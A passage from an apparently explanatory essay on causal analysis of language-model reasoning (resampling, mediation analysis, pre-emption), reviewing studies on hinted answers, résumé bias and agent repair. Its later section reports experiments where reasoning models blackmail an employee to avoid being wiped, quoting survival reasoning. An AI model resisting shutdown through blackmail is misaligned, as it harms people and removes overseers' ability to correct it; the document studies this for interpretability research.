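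Such leftovers can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes.

### Restoring the environment

To start again from before the answer, the tester has to return the environment to its earlier state, and the transcript alone is not enough to do this. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles.

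A saved copy of an environment may behave differently from the original even if it looks perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then ran a fixed sequence of actions from each one, with no language model involved. When they restored a state five times with the same seed, the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

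A tester who wants average payment rates doesn't need an exact match with the original run, provided that tools fail at their usual rate. But each continuation should have its own seed. If 100 copies start from the same seed, a tool call that fails in one may fail in all of them, and the interval calculated above will be too narrow.

### Replaying failed refunds and recalls

Canale and Soulis (2026) combined these precautions in *ReplayRCA*, which tests whether one model can find and correct another model's mistake. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where an agent called the worker looks up orders and policies, issues refunds and adjusts stock. In one type of task, a customer asks for compensation for a late delivery. The worker has to find the current policy rather than an outdated one, subtract earlier refunds, and notice a memo that moved the promised delivery dates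 because of a strike. A program checks whether the final refunds are correct to the cent.

The researchers collected runs in which a worker failed, and kept a task only if the worker failed at least two of three attempts. They gave each failed run to another model, which chose one step and wrote a replacement action for it. To restore the environment, they repeated every earlier action and checked that each result matched the recording byte for byte. The worker then continued from the replacement action without further help.

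They did this five times for each replacement. They also replayed the worker's *original* action five times at the same step, as a placebo, and calculated

causal repair = successes after the replacement / 5 − successes after the original / 5

This is a total effect, because the worker regenerates everything after the changed action. The placebo serves the same purpose as the new "yes" runs in the invoice test. Without it, the measured effect of the replacement would include runs in which the worker would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The researchers also discarded explanations and other free text from the replacement action, so that the other model couldn't pass the solution to the worker in that text.

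Across 62 failures averaging 66 steps each, Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the worker's success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not fixed by any model. A strong model scored 17.1 points lower when the researchers made it intervene at the last step instead of letting it choose the step, which suggests that many of these runs had gone wrong earlier.

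A high score shows that the replacement rescued the run, but not that the original action caused the failure, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If a worker has relied on an outdated policy for thirty steps, opening the current policy at step 31 may save the run, even if the action it replaced was harmless. The results also apply only to persistent failures, because the researchers excluded runs in which the worker succeeded more than once in five replays of its own action. With five continuations on each side, the score for one failure can change only in steps of 20 points, so the average over all 62 failures is much more reliable than any single score.

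### Costs and failures

Testing a single alteration takes fairly little compute. For chains as long as those Bogdan and colleagues studied, about 4,200 tokens, 200 continuations take less than a million tokens. Scoring every sentence in such a chain takes about 30 million tokens, because there are 144 sentences, each needs 100 continuations, and a continuation averages about 2,100 tokens. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it works.

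They also studied how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant, using a design that needs less compute. They generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a résumé and continued each chain once from every sentence, rather than continuing one chain many times. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate within each group. This measures the effect of a kind of sentence, such as one calling the applicant overqualified, but not the effect of one sentence in one run.

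Over a long transcript, the continuations diverge for reasons unrelated to the alteration. For a yes-or-no decision with 100 runs on each side, this can widen the interval to at most about ± 0.14. The greater difficulty is that some continuations may never reach the decision. Suppose that in 100 continuations from a "no" answer, the assistant pays 28 times, refuses 52 times, and refers the invoice to a manager 20 times. If the tester leaves out the referrals, the payment rate becomes 28/80 = 0.35 and the total effect appears to be 0.45. But the "no" may have caused the referrals, so the tester should include them in the count, and should decide how to classify them before running the test.

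*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids drift by changing the context at one point and comparing only the agent's next decision. This takes less compute and is less noisy, but it misses any effect that appears later.

Simulated users can bias the result, and more runs won't fix this. Suppose a different assistant pays 80% of the time after "yes". After "no", it asks the supplier for a new certificate and pays if one arrives. If real suppliers send one 40% of the time, the total effect is 0.40. If a language model plays the supplier and sends one 70% of the time, the measured effect is 0.10. The tester should compare the simulated replies with real ones from past cases, and repeat the test with a less cooperative simulated supplier to see how much the result changes.

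Even an accurate total effect doesn't show how the answer affects the decision. One assistant might ignore its reasoning and decide from the bare answer, paying 80% of the time after "yes" and 28% after "no". Another might ignore the bare answer and pay exactly when its reasoning is favourable, which happens 80% of the time after "yes" and 28% after "no". The answer's total effect is 0.52 in both cases. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about agents, where a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect because it changes what the agent does next. The difference matters for correcting the behaviour, because hiding the "yes" or "no" just before the decision would change the first assistant's decisions but not the second's.

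## Dividing the effect between the altered answer and the reasoning it leads to

To divide the total effect of 0.52 between the "no" itself and the reasoning it leads to, the tester needs to know how often the assistant would pay if a "no" were followed by the kind of reasoning the assistant writes after a "yes".

This is a problem in mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the mediator is the reasoning. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) addressed the problem in epidemiology, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave general formulas.

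### Four payment rates

Let R(a′) be the reasoning the assistant writes after the answer a′, and let Y(a, R(a′)) be its decision when that reasoning follows the answer a. The two answers are the same in an ordinary run but differ in a mixed case.

Suppose the answer is "no" but the reasoning comes from a "yes" run. The reasoning is favourable with probability 0.8, and after a "no" the assistant pays with probability 0.7 if the reasoning is favourable and 0.1 if it isn't. The payment rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the answer is "yes" but the reasoning comes from a "no" run, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

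| | Reasoning from "yes" runs | Reasoning from "no" runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Answer "no" | 0.58 | 0.28 |

If we change the answer and keep the reasoning from "yes" runs, the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.58. That is a direct effect of 0.22. If we then switch to reasoning from "no" runs, the rate falls from 0.58 to 0.28, an indirect effect of 0.30. Together they make up the total of 0.52. (The 0.22 is an average of the 0.20 and 0.30 that the tester gets by holding favourable and unfavourable reasoning fixed, weighted by how often each follows a "yes".)

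We can also change the reasoning first. This lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.55, and then changing the answer lowers it to 0.28. In this order, the indirect effect is 0.25 and the direct effect is 0.27.

The two orders give different results only because the answer and the reasoning interact. Changing "yes" to "no" lowers the outcome by 0.30 when the reasoning is unfavourable but by 0.20 when it is favourable. The change also lowers the chance of favourable reasoning by 0.5, so the two results differ by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05.

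Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, write out both orders. They call an effect "pure" if the other variable is still at its original setting and "total" if it has already changed. So the pure direct effect of 0.22 goes with a total indirect effect of 0.30, and the pure indirect effect of 0.25 goes with a total direct effect of 0.27.

Pearl renamed the pure direct effect the natural direct effect, and defined the natural indirect effect from the original setting as well. For a change from "yes" to "no", Pearl's formulas are

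natural direct effect = Σ [P(pay | no, r) − P(pay | yes, r)] × P(r | yes)

natural indirect effect = Σ P(pay | yes, r) × [P(r | no) − P(r | yes)]

where the sums run over every possible piece of reasoning *r*. They give −0.22 and −0.25, which add up to only −0.47. Pearl proves that the total effect is instead the natural direct effect of a change minus the natural indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Going from "no" to "yes", the indirect effect is 0.58 − 0.28 = 0.30, and −0.22 − 0.30 = −0.52.

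This causes some confusion, because other writers use "natural indirect effect" for the figure that makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) lists adding up to the total as a property of natural effects. The share of an effect that passes through the reasoning is ambiguous in the same way. For the invoice, that share is 48% (0.25/0.52) in one order and 58% (0.30/0.52) in the other. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting all four payment rates.

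Sometimes the question being asked determines the order. Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring, with men as the starting point. The natural direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as women's. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications and employers still knew they were men.

### Why the mixed case is contested for people

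Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient takes the drug but still takes no aspirin, nothing improves, so the drug has no natural direct effect on this patient. To test this, doctors would have to give the drug while keeping the patient's aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug.

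Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the experiment that would require. Researchers would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return the patient to the state before the experiment, and then give the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. Returning the patient to that earlier state is usually impossible, most obviously if the patient has died. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn, can't separate the two effects without special assumptions.

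Robins and colleagues call a quantity like Y(no, R(yes)) "cross-world" because it combines what happens under one treatment with what happens under another. To calculate it from ordinary data, researchers usually assume cross-world independence, meaning that the value a person's mediator would take under one treatment is independent of how that person would respond under the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, note that critics find this assumption hard to check and to justify from background knowledge.

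The assumption can fail without leaving any sign in the data. Robins and colleagues imagine two studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that harms some patients' sight. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random and a clinic treats the side effect. Outside the trial, people buy the drug from local shops and have no clinic. Some people are readier than others to accept medical care. This doesn't distort the relation between the drug and eyesight in either study, because in the trial it doesn't decide who gets the drug, and outside the trial there is no clinic to use. But if we wanted to know how the shop customers would have fared with a clinic, the usual formula would overstate the damage to their sight, because the people who bought the drug are the same ones who would have gone to the clinic.

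Pearl gave cases where a quantity that no experiment could check matters in practice, in answer to some researchers who conclude that such quantities have no place in science. Robins and Richardson work through one of his cases, which is about cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while everything else in a cigarette acts only by other routes. Smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but the other harms of smoking, and researchers could observe this mixed case once such cigarettes were on sale. Robins and Richardson point out that the example works because it divides smoking into two parts that people can change separately.

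### Running the mixed case on a model

The effect of the assistant's answer also has two such parts, because the model reads the answer twice, once while writing the reasoning and again while deciding. A transplant gives the model a different answer at each reading. For the invoice, the tester does the following.

1. Generate many paragraphs of reasoning after "yes" and many after "no", with the same prompt.
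2. Place every paragraph under both answers.
3. Record the probability of payment for each combination.
4. Average the probabilities separately for each of the four cells in the table.

The tester can rebuild any state of the transcript from its text, so nobody has to be returned to an earlier state. Cross-world independence also holds if the random draws are independent, because the draws that produced a paragraph then don't help predict the draw that determines the payment decision. All the paragraphs must come from the same invoice, because otherwise differences between the suppliers' files would affect the result.

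*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines the natural direct effect as the effect of changing the cause while the mediator is still drawn at random from the same distribution as before. Robins and Richardson object that this definition gives an existing name to a different quantity, and for people the two quantities can differ. But *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) explains that they are equal when cross-world independence holds, so the objection doesn't affect average rates for a model.

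The direct effect needs surprisingly few samples, because each paragraph appears under both answers and most of the variation between paragraphs cancels. With 100 paragraphs from "yes" runs, the 95% interval around the direct effect of 0.22 would be about ± 0.01. The interval around the indirect effect of 0.30 would be about ± 0.07, even with another 100 paragraphs from "no" runs, because it compares different paragraphs. (Real reasoning comes in more than two kinds, so both intervals would be wider in practice.)

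Outside replies complicate the design. Suppose the assistant emails the supplier after answering, and the supplier's reply influences both its reasoning and its decision. When the tester puts reasoning from a "yes" run after a "no" answer, the transcript could contain the reply from either run. Robins and Richardson discuss the same structure in people, where even Pearl's assumptions don't determine the outcome of combining parts from different runs. A tester can run both versions, but they measure different effects. The simplest approach is to move the emails and the reasoning together as one block and count any effect that passes through it as indirect.

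Private reasoning needs similar care, because any effect that passes through private text the model writes after the transplant counts towards the direct effect.

### When the transplanted reasoning doesn't fit

Robins and Richardson treat outcomes as well defined even for combinations of treatments that nobody ever receives, though they grant that this can be "metaphysically suspect". With a language model, the outcome always exists, because the model will compute a probability of payment after any text. But a probability computed after a very unlikely text may not be informative about ordinary runs.

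The figure of 0.58 depends on the assumption that favourable reasoning has the same effect whichever run it comes from. Suppose that half of the favourable paragraphs from "yes" runs state that the supplier is verified, and that the assistant treats the contradiction with "no" as a warning and pays only 30% of the time in those cases. Its payment rate after a "no" followed by favourable reasoning from a "yes" run falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the mixed rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The direct effect is now 0.38 and the indirect effect 0.14. The total is still 0.52, so the tester could not tell from it that the contradiction had moved 0.16 from the indirect effect to the direct effect.

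The error can also make the reasoning seem to matter more than it does. If the assistant instead trusts those paragraphs over the "no" and pays 90% of the time, the mixed rate becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the indirect effect appears to be 0.38.

Scoring how likely the model is to write each paragraph after either answer helps the tester find paragraphs that don't fit one of the answers. The tester can then calculate the four rates twice, once with all the paragraphs and once with only those about equally likely after both answers. If the results are close, contradictions between answers and paragraphs probably aren't distorting the division of the effect. If the results differ, the total effect is still sound, but its division between the answer and the reasoning is in doubt.

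### A professor's hint

Macar and colleagues ran one half of this design by taking the opening of a chain of reasoning written with a hint and placing it after the same question without the hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model general exam questions with hints that favoured a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

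They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end. At each cut, they placed the sentences so far after the unhinted question and generated 100 continuations. The rate of the hinted answer rose as they included more sentences, usually gradually. Without the hint, the model didn't immediately abandon the reasoning it was given. Across the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30% less common with the hint than without it.

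Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases accumulate. The alternative is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model has already settled on the hinted answer and writes reasoning to justify it. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this explanation, since the hint made arguments for the hinted answer more likely. But they consider the reasoning genuine, though biased, and add that hints leave a model's response unchanged more than 80% of the time.

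The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the chains studied ended in the hinted answer. If a chain ends in B, continuations from later points in it will end in B more often, with or without a hint. A good comparison would be chains that reached the same wrong answer with no hint in the prompt. If their curves look the same, the gradual shape comes from reasoning towards an answer rather than from hints.

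Choosing chains by their outcome also inflates the indirect effect. Suppose a tester transplants only the "yes" paragraphs that ended in payment. Of these, 0.72/0.80 = 90% are favourable, compared with 80% of all "yes" paragraphs. When paired with a "no", these paragraphs give a payment rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the indirect effect appears to be 0.36 when it is 0.30.

The experiment also omits the mixed case most relevant to rationalisation, which pairs the hinted question with unhinted reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. Suppose the rate is also 60% when hinted reasoning is placed under the plain question, and when unhinted reasoning is placed under the hinted question. Either the hint or the reasoning is then enough to produce the whole effect. Adding hinted reasoning to the plain question attributes all 40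 points to the reasoning, while replacing it with unhinted reasoning under the hinted question attributes none, because the rate stays at 60%. Moving hinted reasoning to the plain question can show that the reasoning is persuasive on its own, but not that the model needed it while the hint was there.

### Both mixed cases, with three kinds of hint

Paul and colleagues applied mediation analysis to written reasoning in *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) by altering the reasoning and examining the model's predictions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used it to divide the effect of a hint, running both mixed cases. For the direct effect, they added a hint to the question and kept the model's original reasoning. For the indirect effect, they kept the original question and inserted the reasoning the model had written with the hint. In each case they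 recorded the change in the probability of the hinted answer. Both effects are measured from the unhinted case, as in Pearl's definitions, so they need not add up to the total effect.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of multi-step questions, using reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero in every combination of model and question set, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma on two of the question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

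The type of hint also mattered. The direct effect was generally larger when a line of metadata gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right options in worked examples. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model can take an answer straight from metadata and justify it afterwards, but has to use a subtler cue while it reasons.

Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, behaved differently. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both question sets. When the reasoning it had written with the hint was placed under the plain question, the model became *less* likely to give the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava think the reasoning may have been limiting the hint's influence. When the indirect effect is negative, it makes little sense to speak of the share of the effect that passes through the reasoning.

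Two details make the positive results harder to interpret. First, the language model that checked the reasoning for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Second, the reasoning sometimes stated an answer. If the transplanted text includes "so the answer is B", the model may just copy the B, which would make the indirect effect large even if the argument is poor. A paragraph in the invoice test that ends "I will therefore pay" has the same problem. The tester should either cut such sentences from every paragraph or treat the first statement of the decision as the decision.

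Other recent studies use mediation terms without dividing an effect in this way. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) has a model describe imagined visual steps in words before answering. The input strongly affected the model's internal states during these descriptions, and corrupting the descriptions strongly affected the answer. These results don't establish how much of the input's effect on the answer passes through the descriptions, because the changes the input makes to the text may not be the ones that matter to the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that the same features had similar effects whether a model reasoned first or answered directly. These effects come from two separate runs, so they aren't two parts of one effect. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats a reasoning model's private thinking and its visible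 reasoning as separate variables, and the invoice test would need to do the same for any model that has both.

### Names on a résumé

Macar and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning about whether to interview Black female and White male candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. Sentences that were more common for one group tended to push the decision in the direction of the known bias, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.25, p = 0.004).

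For each of eight résumés, they then estimated how much of the effect of ethnicity and gender passed through the reasoning. The average was 77.5%, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight. They used a regression on the original chains, without regenerating or transplanting any text. The regression predicted the decision from the candidate's group and from whether each of 16 types of sentence appeared.

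A regression of this kind can't distinguish a sentence that changes the decision from one that only states it. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which goes with a refusal 99% of the time but has a minuscule causal effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision. If a sentence like that were among the 16 types, the regression would attribute almost the whole effect to the reasoning, even if the name had influenced the decision just before the model wrote the sentence. The share attributed to the reasoning could also be too low, because any effect that passed through text outside the 16 types counts as direct.

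A tester could check the 77.5% figure with a transplant, putting the reasoning about the White male candidate under the Black female candidate's name and vice versa. Names and pronouns in the reasoning would contradict the new prompt, so the tester would first replace them with neutral words, as Macar and colleagues did before grouping their sentences, and would cut any sentence that states the decision. If the regression is roughly right, changing only the name in the prompt should produce about a quarter of the original gap in interview rates.

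## When the model reaches the same decision by another route

Altered text may have mattered even when the total effect is near zero. An assistant that loses one reason for paying an invoice may find another, or write the same one again two sentences later. The payment rate then hardly changes, even if the text that the tester removed led to payment in the original run.

### The back-up assassin

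Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect and, by doing so, stops a back-up from producing it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a drink and kills the victim. If he hadn't poisoned it, a back-up assassin would have. The first assassin clearly caused the death, even though the victim would have died whatever he did.

Lewis can handle this case with chains of dependence. Suppose the back-up goes home as soon as she sees the poison go in. From then on the death depends on the poison, because if it had vanished from the glass, nobody would have been there to replace it. Whether the poison is there at that moment depends on the first assassin. These two dependences form a chain from the assassin to the death, and Lewis requires only such a chain to count the assassin as a cause.

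Chains fail when the back-up is already under way. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If her rock had disappeared at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on any event between Suzy's throw and the shattering, so no chain connects the two.

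Chains can also connect events that we wouldn't call cause and effect. Suppose the supplier's certificate has expired, so the assistant asks for a new one, receives it and pays. The payment depends on the request, which depends on the expiry. The chain makes the expired certificate a cause of the payment, although the assistant would have paid sooner with a current one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption later led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically.

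### Keeping the back-up inactive

Another strategy is to block the back-up and then check whether the effect depends on the cause. This needs a rule about what we may hold fixed, because if we could hold fixed whatever we liked, we could make almost anything look like a cause.

Under a strict rule that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2001, we choose one causal path from the cause to the effect and hold everything off that path as it actually was. For Suzy, the path runs from her throw, through her rock hitting the bottle, to the bottle shattering. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so we hold that fixed. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Stephen Yablo's *De Facto Dependence* (2002) also looks for dependence with suitable facts held fixed, and adds a condition to exclude facts that would create an artificial need for the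 cause.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, allow larger departures from what happened. If we suppose that Billy never threw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. But supposing that Suzy never threw would likewise make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl also require that, with the candidate cause in place, the effect still occurs under the supposition or any part of it, even when we return any of the other variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, and restore the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives even though Billy threw.

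Halpern's 2015 version again permits only actual values. X = x is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and there are some other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′ such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] → the outcome does not occur

where the arrows in the brackets mean that we set the variables to those values. X must also contain nothing superfluous. If W is empty, this is ordinary counterfactual dependence.

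The two versions give different causes for a forest fire when two people each drop a match and either match would have been enough. Under the 2005 version, each match is a cause, because we may suppose that the other person dropped nothing. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition, so only the two matches together are a cause.

Hitchcock later published a counterexample to his own test, and it also applies to every version of Halpern and Pearl's. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under these tests. But without the antidote, the assassin wouldn't have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway.

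The same thing can happen in a transcript. Suppose the assistant writes "A manager has approved invoices over the limit". This leads it to remark that the current invoice is over the limit, and it pays because of the approval. Without the sentence about the manager, it would never have thought about the limit and would have paid anyway. But if a tester deletes that sentence and keeps the remark about the limit, the assistant refuses. The sentence then looks necessary for the payment, although the assistant only needed it because it had prompted the remark.

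Halpern proposes ignoring test situations that are less normal than what actually happened. A situation where an assassin adds the poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so it wouldn't count. For a transcript, a rough substitute is to check how likely the model is to write the kept text after the alteration.

These definitions assume that the causes fully determine the effect, but a language model draws its words at random. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses Halpern's 2015 definition, cites a recent extension by Beckers to models that involve chance. A tester using payment rates can block the back-up and measure how much the rate changes.

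### Removed sentences that return

Suppose the assistant's reasoning contains the sentence "The amount matches the purchase order", and the assistant pays in 80% of runs that continue from there. The tester replaces the sentence with one about something else and regenerates the rest. In 90% of the new runs, the assistant still mentions the matching amount later, and it pays in 80% of those runs. In the other 10%, it never mentions the matching amount, and it pays in 30% of those runs.

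The overall payment rate after the replacement is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. The plain effect of the sentence is therefore 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, but the effect in runs where the content stays absent is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

If the original run mentioned the amount only once, the later mention is like Billy's rock, because it occurs only when the tester removes the first. The tester can keep it out, since Halpern's 2015 test allows holding it as it was in the original run, where it was absent. But if the original run mentioned the amount twice, the mentions are like the two matches. Removing both shows what they did together, and each one counts as a cause only under the 2005 version.

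Single edits are hard to interpret when the model can reach the same decision by another route. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered one reasoning step at a time in four ways, including deleting it, and left the rest in place. The four methods gave highly correlated results. The paper's explanation is that the model can still recover the answer from other steps after losing an important one, which is one reason it gives for preferring to test groups of steps. For the same reason, a low score in the replacement test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the model could do without a step, but doesn't show whether the original run used it.

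Pre-emption also occurs among the internal components of a neural network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes cases where switching off one component activates another. A tester finds the second component only by switching off the first and testing again.

### Resilience and counterfactual++ importance

Macar and colleagues apply the same idea to sentences by removing the content again each time it returns. Their procedure works as follows.

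1. Cut the transcript just before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence whose embedding is most similar to the target's.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, treat the content as having returned. Add one to the count, move to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. The threshold is the median similarity in the experiments, which is loose enough that a later sentence may count as a return because it mentions the same people or emails, even if it makes a different point. A sentence near the end also leaves little text in which its content could return, so comparisons between kinds of sentence are more reliable when the sentences come from similar positions.

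The researchers then compare two scores. The first is the plain regeneration score from *Thought Anchors*, which requires only that the replacement sentence differ in meaning from the original. The second, which they call counterfactual++ importance, requires the content to be absent from the whole continuation:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

As before, Sᵢ is the original sentence, and A and A′ are the outcomes with and without it. Tⱼ is now the sentence at position *j* of the new continuation. In the invoice example, the first score compares a payment rate of 0.75 with 0.80 and is about 0.007 nats. The second compares 0.30 with 0.80 and is about 0.58 nats.

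### Statements about survival in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used both scores to study whether a model that writes about its own survival blackmails Kyle for that reason. They tested the reasoning models Qwen3-235B, Nemotron Ultra, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each model, they took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its function.

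Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds on all four models, and their counterfactual++ scores were very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as by proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher. Plain importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, so the difference appeared only in counterfactual++, which requires the content to stay absent.

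The researchers suggest that the survival statements are rationalisations and do not drive the decision. They also inserted such statements into the reasoning, both off-policy and on-policy, and found almost no effect on the blackmail rate. If they used the same chains, which already led to blackmail, the rate may have had little room to rise, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

When one of two outcomes occurs about 80% of the time, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about three percentage points in that rate. With 100 runs on each side, sampling noise alone would produce an average score of about 0.01. The lower published scores may come from pooling or smoothing the counts, or from outcomes that hardly varied. If nearly every continuation ended in blackmail, most sentences would score close to zero whatever they contributed.

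If anything, the labelling makes the result more surprising. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasised survival. Some planning sentences may therefore have been in the self-preservation group, which should have raised that group's score.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether current models act to preserve themselves. Their measures use only the text, and a model's internal representations may not match what it writes. They still consider the finding informative, because a model working through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. They also note that most of their experiments examine specific prompts, so the result may not extend to self-preservation in other situations.

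With the statements removed, the model could also still reach the same decision from the emails in the prompt, which announce that Kyle will wipe Alex at five o'clock. A tendency to resist shutdown could lead the model both to write about survival and to blackmail Kyle. Deleting the statements would then change nothing, even though the tendency caused the blackmail. To test for that tendency, a researcher would have to change the threat, for example by removing the planned wipe from the emails.

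### The runs that never repeat the content

The counterfactual++ formula keeps only the continuations in which the content never returned. Whether the content returns depends on what the model writes after the alteration, and that text can also affect the decision. The continuations it keeps may therefore differ from the others in more than the missing content.

In the invoice example, 10% of runs never mention the matching amount. Suppose that in most of these runs, the assistant notices a problem with the bank details and spends the rest of its reasoning on that.

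| After the replacement | Share of runs | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|
| The matching amount comes up again | 90% | 0.80 |
| It never comes up, and the assistant objects to the bank details | 9% | 0.25 |
| It never comes up, and there is no objection | 1% | 0.75 |

The last two rows average 0.30, as before. If we could keep the matching amount out of every run without otherwise changing how the reasoning develops, the model would still pay at a rate of 0.25 in the 9% of runs with an objection, and at 0.75 in the other 91%. The overall rate would be 0.09 × 0.25 + 0.91 × 0.75 = 0.705. That is an effect of about 0.10 instead of 0.50, because most of the apparent effect came from the objection.

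The filter can also hide a real effect. In the blackmail scenario, the runs that never return to survival may be those where the model settled on a threat immediately and wrote little else. That would make their blackmail rate high and could cancel out a drop caused by losing the statement, so a score near zero is open to the same objection as a large one.

A tester can avoid this problem by blocking the content one sentence at a time. The model continues as usual, and if a new sentence contains the content, the tester discards only that sentence and draws another from the same point. Every run continues to its decision and counts once. This method keeps the content out of every run, whereas the filter only selects runs that happened not to contain it.

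The filtered runs can also give the right answer if the tester weights them. Each run that passed receives the weight

1 / Π P(Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ | all the text before Tⱼ)

where the product runs over the sentences after the cut. A run that was unlikely to avoid the content counts for more, because it stands in for similar runs that the filter removed. In medical studies, this kind of correction works only if researchers have recorded everything that affects both who drops out and the outcome. A transcript contains all the text that the model had before it at each sentence, so the tester can estimate these probabilities by sampling. In the example, runs with an objection have a weight of 1 and those without have a weight of 91. With 100 continuations, a single run would provide about nine tenths of the total weight, so blocking is far more practical here.

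The resilience procedure is already close to blocking, since it resamples from the point where the content returns instead of abandoning the run. If every run continues until the content is gone, and each counts once, most of the selection disappears, but some can remain. Runs that reach the maximum number of rounds still contain the content, so the formula excludes them. The procedure also moves to the most similar sentence, which may not be where the content first returns, so an earlier mention can stay in the text and the formula then excludes that run too. Repeating the blackmail experiment with blocking at every sentence would show how much the remaining selection matters.

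Another check needs only existing runs. Some continuations that keep the original sentence never mention the matching amount again. If the model also pays in only about 30% of these, the low rate probably comes from the direction of the reasoning and not from the missing sentence.

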